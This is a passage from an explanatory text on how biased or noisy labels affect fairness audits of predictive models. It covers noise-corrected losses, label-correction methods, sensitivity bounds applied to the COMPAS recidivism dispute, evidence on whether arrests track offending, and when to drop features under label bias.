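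The chosen error rates make the problem much worse. For men, α was set to 0.35 and β to 0.55, so 1 − α − β was only 0.1. Each man recorded as positive then counts as 6.5 positives and −5.5 negatives. If about 70% of men are good credit risks, 800 men with such labels provide as much information about the base rate as about 7 men with correct labels. The Adult and law school data had the same error rates but more cases, roughly 33,000 and 19,000. Such weak labels also make the correction very sensitive to mistakes in the estimates. An estimate of β only 0.05 too high would halve 1 − α − β, which doubles the part of the correction that is divided by it.

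#### Correcting labels that have few errors or none

Correction is most likely to do harm when few labels are wrong. In another test, Wang and colleagues left men's labels in the Adult data unchanged and flipped a share of women's labels in both directions. With 10% flipped, the corrected loss widened the gap from 3.9% to 5.2% and lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 82.7%. With 40% flipped, it narrowed the gap from 5.1% to 1.1% and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 80.6%.

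They also applied the corrections with estimated rates to data in which they had flipped nothing, including the unaltered Adult labels discussed earlier.

| Training | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | COMPAS arrests: accuracy | COMPAS arrests: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83.76% | 0.47% | 65.46% | 4.46% |
| Corrected loss | 76.97% | 3.51% | 63.07% | 2.90% |
| Peer loss | 81.20% | 3.76% | 64.98% | 1.85% |

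On Adult, both corrections made the model less accurate and less fair. On the arrest data, the corrections narrowed the fairness gap, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its labels may contain more human bias than Adult's. The evidence for this is weak because they measured the gap against the same possibly biased arrest records, and a method can narrow such a gap without bringing predictions closer to the truth. They warn that correcting accurate labels may increase inequality, and they discourage using their methods just to make a model seem fairer.

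### Better labels do not always give a better model

Some methods change suspicious labels instead of using estimated rates in the loss. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) compared six of them in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*. They took nine public datasets, chose one feature in each to define two groups, and changed some labels in the protected group to positive. In a second version, they also changed some labels outside that group to negative. They then applied each method, trained a logistic regression on the corrected labels, and tested it on the original ones.

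Ordering-based correction trains many models to vote on each label and changes the labels that the largest majorities vote against. It restored the largest share of the original labels, but the resulting model was hardly better than one trained on the altered labels without correction. Clustering-based correction gives each case a label that is common among similar cases. It restored fewer labels, and the resulting model had the smallest gaps in false positive rates but ranked people less accurately. A hybrid method, which relabels doubtful cases only when two very different models agree, offered the best balance.

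The share of correct labels is a poor measure of a correction method because most labels are correct to begin with. In the running example, a method that changes nothing scores 94%, since only 120 of the 2,000 labels are wrong. A method that corrects all 120 but wrongly changes 150 others scores 92.5%, even though it removes the under-recording in group B.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also asked whether an analyst without true labels could evaluate a model on test labels corrected by the same method. Three of the six methods made the model look more accurate than it was. At high error rates, the same three also slightly understated the gap between groups. If a method makes the same mistakes in the training and test labels, predictions that repeat those mistakes count as correct.

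### How far flipped labels stand in for real bias

Nearly all these experiments create label bias by flipping labels at random within a group. Researchers then know the true labels and can vary the error rates, which is hard with real proxies. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic than studying several real measures of the same outcome, but few randomised trials include them. Wang and colleagues also say they lacked suitable real data.

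Experiments that flip labels at random within each group satisfy the assumption of group-dependent error by design. They can test whether an estimator works when its error model is right, but not how often that model is right. Such random flips would not reproduce the wide variation between patients that Jeong and colleagues found in UK Biobank's diabetes diagnoses. Parikh and colleagues used more elaborate simulations, which shrank and enlarged image outlines instead of flipping labels, but they say that these cover only some of the errors that real annotators make.

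The original labels may also be biased. When researchers flip labels in arrest data and test against the unflipped ones, a perfect score means only that the method recovered the arrest records, which may not match the offences committed. The groups can also be artificial. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues chose groups arbitrarily in datasets on subjects such as phishing websites, and note that the results may not carry over to discrimination between people.

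Adriaensen and colleagues tested their correction on two sets of labels that contained human errors. In one, annotators had predicted which of 856 students would pass an exam from information such as gender, study time and alcohol consumption. Other researchers had primed the annotators to be biased against male students. Adriaensen and colleagues used the actual exam results as true labels to calculate the annotators' error rates. Their correction beat the other methods on the F1 score, which balances missed positives against false ones. But it fell further short of a model trained on the true labels than it had in simulations. They suggest that the data contained other biases that their program left out. The annotators' errors probably also varied with the students' features, because the annotators had nothing else to judge by.

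The score in this test rose when the program made a simpler assumption, either that annotators never passed a student who had failed or that they made no errors about girls. One possible reason is that only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, so the estimates of how often annotators wrongly passed a student were imprecise, and setting an imprecise rate to zero can do less harm than using it.

The other test used celebrity photographs that were inconsistently labeled for whether the mouth was slightly open. A model trained on labels that other researchers had cleaned had an F1 score about 10% higher than one trained on the original labels. Correcting for errors related to smiling, blurriness or high cheekbones recovered part of this improvement, and correcting for all three together recovered much more than correcting for any one. Label errors that seem to depend on one attribute may therefore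 depend on several. If the models are evaluated on the biased labels instead, their ranking can reverse. In the student test, this made the competing methods wrongly appear better than the correction.

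## Giving ranges when the distortion cannot be pinned down

When no anchor, gold-standard sample or survey gives a trustworthy error rate, an analyst can run a *sensitivity analysis*. The analyst repeats a calculation under a series of assumed distortions and reports how large the distortion must be to change the conclusion. Readers can then judge whether a distortion of that size is plausible.

### Bounds from the recorded table

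Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova developed this approach in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) for audits of tools that predict reoffending. They assume that the records contain no false positives, so α is 0, but assume nothing about which positives the records miss. The analyst supplies only the *hidden-positive share*, h, which is the fraction of the whole group that is truly positive but recorded as negative. In group B, h is 120/1,000 = 0.12.

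The calculation starts from four cells, each written as a share of the group:

| | Predicted negative | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded negative | n₀ | n₁ |
| Recorded positive | m₀ | m₁ |

Suppose the model gives a positive prediction to h₁ of the hidden positives and a negative one to h₀, so that h₀ + h₁ = h. Moving the hidden positives from the upper row to the lower one gives the true table, and therefore

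false positive rate = (n₁ − h₁) / (n₀ + n₁ − h)

false negative rate = (m₀ + h₀) / (m₀ + m₁ + h)

precision = (m₁ + h₁) / (n₁ + m₁).

The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, and precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Once h is fixed, only the split between h₀ and h₁ is unknown. Shifting hidden positives from one side to the other moves each measure steadily in one direction, so its extremes come from putting them all on one side. If h is no larger than n₀ or n₁, the limits are

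(n₁ − h) / (n₀ + n₁ − h) ≤ false positive rate ≤ n₁ / (n₀ + n₁ − h)

m₀ / (m₀ + m₁ + h) ≤ false negative rate ≤ (m₀ + h) / (m₀ + m₁ + h)

m₁ / (n₁ + m₁) ≤ precision ≤ (m₁ + h) / (n₁ + m₁).

If h is larger than one of those cells, that cell limits how many hidden positives can be on its side.

The model in the running example selected 144 of B's 180 recorded positives and 82 of its 820 recorded negatives. Its recorded true positive rate was 80% in both groups. With 120 hidden positives in B, the actual rate for B is at least 144/300 = 48%, if the model selected none of them, and at most (144 + 82)/300 = 75%, if all 82 selected recorded negatives are hidden positives. Even the upper bound is below A's 80%, so the model has a lower true positive rate for B whichever recorded negatives are the hidden positives. The table gives the bounds for other values of h.

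| h in group B | Implied base rate | Lowest true positive rate | Highest true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 63% | 84% |
| 0.10 | 28% | 51% | 81% |
| 0.12 | 30% | 48% | 75% |
| 0.15 | 33% | 44% | 68% |

The conclusion becomes certain when h passes about 0.10. An auditor who can't estimate h but has good reason to think it is above this value can still report that the model finds a smaller share of the positives in B.

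### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), published by the news organisation ProPublica, compared these scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk (a score above 4). Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

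Critics replied that the tool's precision was similar for both groups, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones, and that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest. Several researchers then proved that an imperfect tool cannot equalise both precision and error rates when the groups' recorded rearrest rates differ, as they did here (about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones). On one reading, the unequal error rates are just a by-product of unequal rearrest rates.

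Fogliato and colleagues tested that reading by supposing that the two groups actually reoffend at the same rate. If the records for Black defendants are complete, this requires h = 0.12 for white defendants, which means that the records miss 23% of white reoffenders. The published rates imply these numbers for every 1,000 white defendants:

| | Rated low risk | Rated higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 464 | 142 |
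| New arrest | 188 | 206 |

Adding 120 hidden offenders gives 514 reoffenders and 486 others. The false positive rate is then at least (142 − 120)/486, or 5%, and at most 142/486, or 29%. The same method gives the other ranges.

| | Black defendants, recorded | White defendants, recorded | White, all hidden offenders rated low | White, all hidden offenders rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 29% | 5% |
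| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 60% | 37% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% | 59% | 94% |

No placement raises white defendants' false positive rate to 45% or lowers their false negative rate to 28%, so equal reoffence rates would not have made the error rates equal. COMPAS would have been underestimating white defendants' risk, because a score that matches their arrests leaves out the offenders the police missed.

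Most ways of splitting the 120 hidden offenders between higher and lower risk make the disparities larger than the recorded ones. The gap in false positive rates widens if COMPAS rated more than 28 of them as higher risk, and the gap in false negative rates widens if it rated fewer than 63 that way. Any number between 28 and 63 widens both gaps, and no number narrows both. The gap in precision widens above about 26, but in the opposite direction, with white defendants having the higher precision. If we count every possible split equally, about 77% widen the false positive gap, 52% the false negative gap and 78% the precision gap. Some splits are much more plausible than others, so these percentages are not probabilities.

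*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a separate error, made in constructing the dataset, raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, but the value of h that equalises the groups depends on the rearrest rates, so it could differ from 0.12 with corrected data.

#### If the records miss offenders in both groups

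For simplicity, the example assumes that the records for Black defendants are complete, but the formulas apply to each group separately. If h is 0.12 in both groups, the false positive rate is between 27% and 60% for Black defendants and between 5% and 29% for white defendants, so the ranges overlap slightly. The false negative rate is between 23% and 42% for Black defendants and between 37% and 60% for white defendants, so these ranges also overlap.

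Either gap could therefore disappear, but not both together. Closing the false positive gap requires nearly all the hidden Black offenders to have higher-risk ratings and nearly all the hidden white ones to have low-risk ratings. Closing the false negative gap requires mostly the opposite ratings.

### Narrowing the ranges with an assumption

The extreme placements look unlikely, but the recorded data cannot rule them out. Fogliato and colleagues give an example with a single yes-or-no feature. Everyone with the feature reoffends, but the police catch only 60% of them. Fewer than half of the people without it reoffend, and the police catch all who do. A model trained on arrests gives people with the feature a 60% chance of arrest and rates them as high risk, so every reoffender the police miss is rated high risk. The same arrest records would fit a population in which the police catch every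 reoffender with the feature and miss only reoffenders without it.

In a less contrived simulation, the chance of getting caught rose or fell smoothly with a person's risk. The hidden offenders then had a mixture of ratings, never all on one side. The full ranges are therefore probably too wide, but narrowing them requires an assumption about who escapes arrest.

If the police miss reoffenders at random within each group, COMPAS rated 52% of hidden white reoffenders as higher risk, the same share as for recorded ones. With h = 0.12, the ranges for white defendants then shrink to single values, with a false positive rate of 16%, a false negative rate of 48% and a precision of 77%.

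A weaker assumption gives a range for the share of hidden offenders whom COMPAS rated as higher risk. Fogliato and colleagues think this share is unlikely to exceed the share among recorded offenders, so 52% is a reasonable maximum. A reasonable minimum is 23%, the share of white defendants without a new arrest whom COMPAS rated as higher risk. The false positive rate is then between 16% and 23%, the false negative rate between 48% and 54%, and precision between 67% and 77%. All three disparities are at least as large as the recorded ones throughout these ranges. The minimum could be too high if the people who escape arrest also escaped it in the past, because a short arrest record lowers the score.

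The recorded table can also contradict an assumption. If the records in group B missed positives at random, the model would have selected 80% of the 120 hidden positives, or 96 people. But it selected only 82 recorded negatives in total, so if h is 0.12, the misses cannot be random.

### How few hidden offenders can reverse a finding

Some audit results change at much smaller values of h. Fogliato and colleagues tested whether white and Black defendants with the same COMPAS score were equally likely to reoffend. In a logistic regression on recorded arrests, race had no significant effect after controlling for the score. With h at 0.04 for white defendants, some placements of the hidden offenders produced a significant effect, and at 0.07 all of them did. A chi-squared test, which compares the groups at each score separately, was even more sensitive to hidden offenders. It took only 20 hidden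 white offenders, all with a score of 8, for COMPAS to fail this test, and 30 when the researchers limited the hidden offenders at each score to a tenth of the recorded ones.

COMPAS's ability to rank defendants is similarly uncertain. Its recorded AUC was about 0.69 for both groups. For white defendants, the true value could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76 if h is 0.05, and from 0.51 (hardly better than guessing) to 0.84 if h is 0.12.

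Another re-analysis, *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), also considered how soon people were rearrested. In the low-risk category, the share of Black defendants with a new arrest was up to 6.5 percentage points higher than that of white defendants. This difference could be fully explained if 6.5% of the low-risk white defendants had reoffended without being arrested.

#### The Pennsylvania sentencing data

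In Pennsylvania, hidden offenders could make a tool that looks biased fair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from records of people whom the state's criminal courts sentenced between 2004 and 2006, and tested it on about 55,000 others. White offenders had fewer rearrests than Black offenders with the same score, so the tool appeared to overestimate their risk. (One passage in the paper says "underestimates", but the results show the opposite.)

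The logistic regression test no longer detected this bias for some placements once h reached 0.03. The chi-squared test could miss it with as few as 1,001 hidden offenders among 31,607 white offenders. The records already showed 13,552 white reoffenders, so the police would have had to miss only 6.9% of the true total (1,001 of 14,553). This minimum requires 88% of the hidden offenders to be in the top half of the scores. If they were spread more evenly, more would be needed.

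Correcting the tool to match recorded arrests would mean lowering white offenders' scores relative to Black offenders' scores. If the records miss about 7% more of the white reoffenders, that correction would introduce a bias instead of removing one.

### Whether arrests track offending equally

A plausible value of h has to come from evidence about how often offenders escape arrest. If the records miss a share β of reoffenders, and the recorded rate is ρ, then

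h = ρβ / (1 − β).

With COMPAS's recorded rate of 39% for white defendants, a β of 0.1 gives an h of about 0.04.

The recorded labels give little guidance. Fogliato and colleagues applied the highest-score method to the COMPAS data with four types of model, and estimated β at 0.12 to 0.18 for white defendants and 0.07 to 0.12 for Black defendants. A related method, which assumes that the features fully determine who reoffends, gave about 0.55 for white defendants and 0.43 for Black defendants. The researchers attribute these results to false assumptions and poor predictions.

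#### Violent crime

Police incident reports are better evidence because they often describe offenders the police have not arrested. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) studied about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
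|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

The police arrested a larger share of white offenders than of Black offenders for every offence. Records of violent crime therefore appear to miss a larger share of Black offenders, so the COMPAS example may have its assumption backwards.

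Much of the gap comes from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black, compared with 54% and 57% in and around Nashville. Within each city, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into offences against Black victims, or that communities with little trust in the police cooperate less. When they used regressions to adjust for the circumstances of each incident, the direction of the remaining racial difference depended on which incidents they included.

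These arrest rates are not direct estimates of 1 − β. They exclude crimes that nobody reported, so the true rates are probably lower. But COMPAS counts a person as a reoffender after a single new arrest. Someone who commits three assaults, each with a 43% chance of arrest, has an 81% chance of at least one arrest if the chances are independent.

#### Drug offences

For drug offences, the evidence mostly points the other way. *Association of Racial Disparity of Cannabis Possession Arrests Among Adults and Youths* cites a 2013 American Civil Liberties Union report, according to which Black people were almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for cannabis possession, although both groups used cannabis at about the same rate.

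The size of this difference depends on how researchers measure offending. *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use* reports from a national survey that non-Hispanic Black people made up 13% of the past year's cannabis users but accounted for 24% of the purchases and 23% of the users' drug arrests. Their share of arrests was therefore 1.8 times their share of users, but almost equal to their share of purchases. Purchases may be the better measure of exposure to the police, but they do not show whether the police patrol some buyers' neighbourhoods more heavily.

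The direction of the bias may therefore differ between a tool that predicts any arrest and one that predicts arrest for violence. Arrests can also overstate offending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that parole, probation and other release conditions affect rearrest more directly than they affect reoffending. If the police arrest people who have committed no new crime, α is above 0 and the simple bounds no longer hold.

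#### Using outside information to limit the bias

Outside information can rule out some distortions without giving a single value. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) examines racial disparity in police use of force, where the police may also be biased in whom they stop. It measures this hidden bias with a number, Γ, which equals 1 when there is none. Its conclusion changed once Γ reached 1.33. It then used the racial make-up of each area to limit how large the bias could be there, but this raised the threshold only to 1.36, and a bias of that size was possible in most of the areas.

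### Ranges from limits on both error rates

An analyst may know that neither error rate exceeds some limit. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, calculate what such limits imply when language models supply the labels. If α is at most α_max and β is at most β_max, the base rate π satisfies

(ρ − α_max) / (1 − α_max) ≤ π ≤ ρ / (1 − β_max),

where ρ is the recorded rate. The lower limit assumes that the records contain as many false positives as possible and miss nobody. The upper limit assumes that they contain no false positives and miss as many people as possible.

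Suppose 18% of group B's records are positive. If the records wrongly mark at most 2% of the true negatives as positive and miss at most half of the true positives, B's base rate is between 0.16/0.98, or about 16%, and 0.18/0.5, or 36%. Since A's rate is 30%, the analyst cannot tell which group has the higher rate.

Chen and colleagues prove that without such limits the base rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, even if true positives are at least as likely as true negatives to receive a positive label. This is because the two groups could still be equally likely to receive one, which would make the labels uninformative.

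The researchers tested the method on 1,000 text responses, of which experts had judged 65% to be toxic. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% as toxic. It correctly labelled 79.5% of the toxic responses and 87.1% of the others, which puts the base rate between 50% and 71%. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in those two accuracy figures, the range widened to between 47% and 74%. Adding labels from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 did not narrow either range, because both models were less accurate and the method allows for the possibility that all three make the same mistakes. Keeping only the number of "toxic" labels for each response, and not which model gave them, would have widened the range from 50%–71% to 35%–73%.

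### Decisions that need only the direction of the bias

Some decisions are the same wherever in the range the true value lies. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies outcomes that are missing rather than wrong, such as the later conduct of defendants refused bail. In some cases, the available data show that an algorithm offers a poor trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates. Researchers can then construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and selects them at rates at least as similar, whatever the missing outcomes are, so an organisation could adopt it without estimating those outcomes.

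When labels are wrong, knowing the direction of the bias can help developers decide which features a model should use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that a feature can improve predictions of the recorded label while making predictions of the true label worse. Including every feature that improves predictions, as developers usually do, can therefore make a model less accurate on the true label.

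Suppose 200 people have the same age and arrest record, and half of them live in a heavily policed area. People there needed fewer offences to get the same record, so they are less likely to reoffend than the other half.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 40 | 50 |
| Share of reoffenders arrested | 50% | 20% |
| Recorded as reoffending | 20 | 10 |

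A model trained on arrests ranks everyone in the heavily policed area as higher risk. If a support programme has 100 places for the people most likely to reoffend, it fills them all from that area and reaches 40 reoffenders. A model without the area can't distinguish between the 200 people, so the programme reaches 45 on average. An analyst who knew the arrest rates of 50% and 20% would do best to correct for them and keep the area, which would raise the number to 50. Leaving the area out is useful when the analyst knows the direction of the bias but not its size.

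#### The condition for dropping a feature

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule for a feature that enters the model's prediction as a straight line. Among people who are alike in the other features, suppose that a one-unit increase in this feature goes with a change of c in the recorded label and d in the true label, on average. If V is the feature's average variance among such people, including it changes the mean squared error on the true label by

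V c (c − 2d).

If c and d have opposite signs, or d is 0, this is positive and the feature makes predictions worse. An analyst can calculate c from the data but needs outside knowledge to determine the sign of d.

The formula also shows that including the feature can increase the error even when c and d have the same sign. If c is positive, the error increases whenever d is less than half of c. But when the signs agree, the feature may still improve the ranking of people, so whether to include it depends on how the organisation will use the scores.

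Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with simulated arrests that depend on both behaviour and neighbourhood. Under the equations in the 2023 preprint of their paper, the two thresholds can be far apart. With the main settings, c and d have opposite signs only while the correlation between policing and behaviour is below about 0.09, but leaving out the neighbourhood gives a lower squared error until the correlation reaches about 0.38.

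#### Arrest and health data

The researchers then used 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The true offences were unknown, so the researchers simulated them with the formula

log odds of reoffending = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ_Z Z,

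where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise, and ρ_Z is the assumed effect of the district. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending outside such a district. If ρ_Z is −0.5, the chance inside it is 31%.

The model without the district had the higher AUC on the simulated offences when ρ_Z was negative, and the model with it did better when ρ_Z was sufficiently positive. The experiment cannot show which value of ρ_Z is realistic, but it reduces the choice of model to a question that criminologists can investigate. Some research suggests that policing affects records in this way. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study in which speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjustment for actual speeding, based on mobile-phone movements.

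The health example has a measured outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic version of the data from the health-cost audit to train two models to predict medical costs. The larger model had 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race. The smaller one kept only the 128 that described current health. Among the patients each model selected, they counted those who had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. The smaller model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients. Past costs help predict future costs partly because they reflect access to care, so a model that uses them favours people who spend a lot as well as people who are ill.

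This test removed 22 features together, so it does not show which of them caused the harm. It also does not show that developers should always leave out race, because including race helped in the cancer study described earlier, where the distortion was in a feature and not in the outcome.

Dropping a feature does not restore missing positives, so the predicted chances remain too low wherever the records are incomplete. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting true labels for a small sample to check the choice of features. The sample may be too small to train a model but large enough to show whether a feature improves or worsens the model's predictions.
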